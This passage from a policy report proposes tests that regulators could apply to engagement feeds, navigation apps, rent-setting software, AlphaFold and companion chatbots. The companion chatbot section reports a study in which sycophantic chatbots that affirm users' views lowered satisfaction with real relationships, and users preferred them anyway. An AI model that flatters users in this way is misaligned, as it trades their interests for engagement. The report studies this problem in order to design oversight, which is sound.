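Aguirre mostly uses the tests in the first way, since the safe harbors leave ordinary liability and existing regulation in place. *Keep the Future Human* also names "personalized persuasion, attention capture, and manipulation" as a significant threat from the AI that the proposal would permit.

Aguirre expects addictive feeds to develop into AI-generated content customized for each person, using that person's reactions to hold their attention. AI assistants from technology companies may also replace search engines and feeds as the main way to influence customers. Aguirre writes that society's failure to control these dynamics so far "does not bode well".

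The essay suggests that rules on privacy, data rights and manipulation could reduce the problem. Aguirre thinks that "loyal" AI assistants might come closer to addressing its cause. They would have a fiduciary duty to put their users' interests first, as lawyers must for their clients, and people could get them from public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies.

Privacy rules would give a ranker less data to learn from. A ban on manipulation would be harder to enforce, because a ranker can change people's tastes without anyone at the company intending it to. A loyal assistant could reorder a feed to suit what its user wants on reflection, much as researchers' browser extensions have reordered feeds in experiments. However, hostile posts often harm people other than their readers. A Buddhist nationalist with a perfectly loyal assistant might have seen just as many posts attacking the Rohingya.

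The feed exposes a weakness in the lower tiers of Aguirre's scheme, though it does not refute the scheme as a way of preventing loss of control. Aguirre lists AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, among the least problematic systems because it is capable but "narrow and very controllable". A feed ranker also fits that description, since engineers can change its weights or switch it off, yet it affects billions of people a day. If it is placed in tier 1, the company may have no duty to measure those effects, and ordinary regulators and courts would then lack the evidence they need.

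Aguirre wants autonomous tools to come with guarantees, meaning a stated probability of some event and a reason to believe that probability. For a feed, the equivalent would be an estimate of the harm it does in normal use. Five more tests could help a regulator decide when to demand that estimate.

### Exposure and proxies

Exposure is the easiest to measure:

exposure = people affected × sessions per person × length of a session

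EU law already takes into account how many people a platform reaches. *DSA Recital 76*, an explanatory passage in the Digital Services Act, states that very large platforms may cause different societal risks from smaller ones and should therefore meet the highest standard of diligence. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the risks they must assess include those arising from a service's design and ordinary use, so the duty does not depend on a malfunction.

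We suggest adding frequency and duration of use to the criteria, because the number of users alone can be misleading. If 100 million people each spend three hours a year on tax software, their total exposure is 300 million hours. If the same number each spend half an hour a day on a feed, the total is about 18 billion hours a year, or 61 times as much.

Exposure does not measure the harm in an average hour. Vendrov and Nixon could estimate the total harm from recommenders only by guessing that better ones would improve users' time by 1%. *What is the harm in size* (2021), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that laws based on size rest on an assumption that size and potential harm are related. Exposure is therefore a better reason to investigate a system than to restrict it.

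The proxy test is whether a system optimizes recorded behaviour as a stand-in for people's benefit, and whether the company checks that the two still match. It draws on the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, in which researchers and industry experts recommend that platforms disclose their ranking weights and the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users. They also recommend that platforms disclose how they evaluate product teams, since companies reward teams for short-term gains in usage. The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) describes long-term value as results that fit users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences".

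Turning these recommendations into a test is also this report's suggestion. Applying the test would require judgment, because a company could satisfy it on paper by running a yearly survey and ignoring the answers.

### Adaptation

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, provide a way to measure how far a company can change the people who use its system. They define performative power as

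*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

*n* is the number of people, and the sum runs over all of them. *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the same person would do if the company adopted algorithm *f*. The distance between them is the size of the change, E is its expected value, and "sup" selects the algorithm that would produce the largest average change. The people can be viewers, whose watch time may change, or creators, who may make different videos.

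A regulator does not need to try every possible algorithm, because the effect of any one of them gives a lower limit on performative power. For example, let *z* be 1 for a person who follows a conservative account on X and 0 for everyone else. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed such an account by 3.7 percentage points. The average size of the change per person cannot be smaller than the change in the average, so X's performative power over this behaviour was at least about 0.037 for that group. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.5 to 7.0 points, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

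Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning from steering. A company with little performative power can do little better than predict what people will do anyway, but if it has a lot, it can profit by making them more predictable. In their theoretical model, personalization increases this power and competition reduces it. Competition between just two firms can eliminate it if they offer perfect substitutes.

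Real feeds are not perfect substitutes, because people want to be where their friends are. Competition could also reduce each company's power without reducing the total effect on users. If every platform ranks by engagement, users who switch still get an engagement ranker. Hardt and colleagues propose their measure mainly for competition policy, and this report suggests using it as a safety test. It would have to be combined with evidence of harm, because the formula counts changes for the better and for the worse alike.

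### Reversal and comparison

In Williams and Yampolskiy's scheme, an AI's correctability depends on whether people can replace it. The reversal test is whether its *effects* go away once they do. On X, some effects remained, because people who turned the algorithm off kept following accounts they had found through it.

The EU's AI Act contains a legal version of this test. *Article 7*, due to take effect in December 2027, allows the European Commission to add uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI. One criterion for adding a use, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is how easily people can correct or reverse its outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission can add only systems intended for areas already on the list, so the criterion does not automatically apply to feeds.

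A company passes the comparison test if it keeps a group of people whom its system has not affected. Without such a group, nobody can say what would have happened if the system had not been used. *Better Feeds* recommends continuous "holdout" experiments, in which the platform exempts some users from design changes for at least 12 months. The platform would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check the experiments.

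Holdouts are good at catching small changes that accumulate. If a company makes 50 changes in a year and each raises time spent by 0.1%, no user will notice any of them, but by the end of the year the holdout group will be spending about 5% less time than other users. A large platform could also detect very small effects on well-being. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, it would need about 157,000 survey answers from each group. The two groups together would make up less than 0.02% of Instagram's daily users.

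But users in such a holdout keep last year's ranker, so the experiment measures the effect of a year of changes, not of engagement ranking as a whole. To measure that, the company would have to give some people a different kind of ranker, preferably starting with new users, who have not yet built a network with the old ranker's help. It would also have to assign whole communities to the same ranker, to capture effects that pass between friends. Neither requirement is in the institute's proposal. Assigning whole communities would mean the experiment needs more people, because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

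### Five systems compared

A useful set of tests has to separate feeds from systems that hardly anyone worries about. The table applies the old and new tests to five systems. Most entries are judgments that others could dispute.

| Test | Engagement feed | Navigation app | Rent-setting software | AlphaFold | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coupling | High for rumours, low for mood | High | Medium | Low | Low |
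| Worst single failure | Hours of bad posts | A city's traffic jammed | A month of wrong rents | Wasted experiments | A user's death |
| Exposure | Very high | High | High, if tenants count | Low | High and growing |
| Optimizes a behavioural proxy? | Yes | Mostly no | No | No | Depends on the company |
| Do people adapt? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Do effects outlast it? | Some do, on X | Few | Some | Yes, as knowledge | Unknown |
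| Comparison needed | Communities with another ranker | Cities without the app | Cities without the software | None | Users of a different chatbot, and non-users |

The old tests make the navigation app look more dangerous than the feed. A bad route recommendation can fill a road within minutes, and someone who hijacked the app could delay ambulances across a city. The app also fails the adaptation test. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses traffic as an example of performative power, because a platform can change traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes. But the app's objective, a shorter journey, is close to what drivers want, and most of its effect on traffic would end soon after they stopped using it.

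Rent-setting software recommends a price for each apartment, usually to increase the landlord's income. A single mistake costs a tenant or landlord a modest amount, and the landlord can override it. But if the software raised rents by an unremarkable $20 a month in 3 million apartments, tenants would pay an extra $720 million a year. (These numbers are invented.)

The proxy test misses this case because the software's users are landlords, who want higher income. The exposure test also misses it if a regulator counts only users. Both tests need to cover everyone a system affects, which would also help with feeds that make readers hostile to people outside the platform.

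AlphaFold meets almost all the criteria. Its predictions may change which proteins scientists study, but they don't change the proteins' shapes. Its effects persist because people can't unlearn a published structure, so the reversal test makes sense only for harmful effects.

### The companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is usually a general language model that people use as a friend or confidant. The "narrow" safe harbor would not cover it, because Aguirre classifies even GPT-4 as strongly general. A company might still argue that the chatbot is passive. Companion chatbots are a useful boundary case because most of their possible harms, like a feed's, would come from many ordinary interactions.

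Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, tested one design choice, sycophancy, which they define as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. All three chatbots used the same OpenAI model with different instructions.

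People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their lower satisfaction seemed to come from comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot, since they felt nearly as well understood by it.

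If everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.20 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average would rise from 2.28% to 3.59%. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly warn that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. They found no sign that the main effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties.

The result may overstate the effect of ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it shows the effect of flattery but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot. In that respect, the study is more like the trials that isolate a ranker than the studies that measure a whole platform.

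In a separate study by the same team, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that optimized for return visits might therefore select for flattery, which the proxy test is meant to catch. The finding is also a problem for Aguirre's loyal assistants, because a company can't establish loyalty simply by letting users choose the assistant they like.

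Other evidence is less clear. Fang and colleagues' four-week chatbot trial, which Li and colleagues cite, found no significant effect from varying how people interacted with the chatbot or the kind of conversation they had. The trial linked heavier use to worse outcomes, but the link may not be causal because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. These results are compatible with the sycophancy study, since the two trials varied different features and the sycophancy study also found no effect on emotional well-being.

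*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, 217 described companionship as part of the relationship, up from 173. This study has the same weakness as Fang and colleagues' finding about heavy use, because people whose friendships are failing may turn to a chatbot. Li and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

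### Tests that catch too much

Each of the new tests would flag harmless systems if a regulator used it alone. The exposure test would flag spam filters and weather forecasts. Nearly every online shop and search engine learns from clicks, so the proxy test would cover most of the commercial internet. The adaptation test would flag anything that changes behaviour, including a campaign that persuades people to stop smoking. The reversal test would flag schools unless it also required the lasting effects to be harmful.

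Keeping a comparison group is different because it produces evidence and does not mark a system as dangerous. It can still be too demanding, since a start-up with 20,000 users could never collect 157,000 survey answers per group, and a year-long experiment is unnecessary for a program that sorts photographs.

A regulator could combine the tests, requiring developers to keep a comparison group and publish the results when a system has high exposure and either a behavioural proxy or strong adaptation. This rule would cover engagement feeds, many companion chatbots and, if tenants counted, rent-setting software, but not AlphaFold. It would also cover the navigation app, which would be a false alarm, but the app's developer would have to run an experiment, not apply for a license or accept stricter liability. Li and colleagues suggest a similar principle for AI in general, that a limited tool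 for an isolated task need not undergo the same evaluation as a persistent personal adviser.

The rule would reduce people's privacy, because studying their moods over a year requires sensitive information about them. Li and colleagues warn that safety research must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data and keeping it for a limited time. Anonymous surveys of large groups would be less intrusive than having a company read users' conversations for signs of distress.

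A regulator with a precise estimate of harm would still have to decide how much to allow. The AI Act's criteria include the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, and drug regulators also accept some side effects in exchange for a cure. But with a feed, one person may enjoy the videos while another suffers from the hostility they stir up, so adding up benefits and harms would not settle whether the trade-off was fair.
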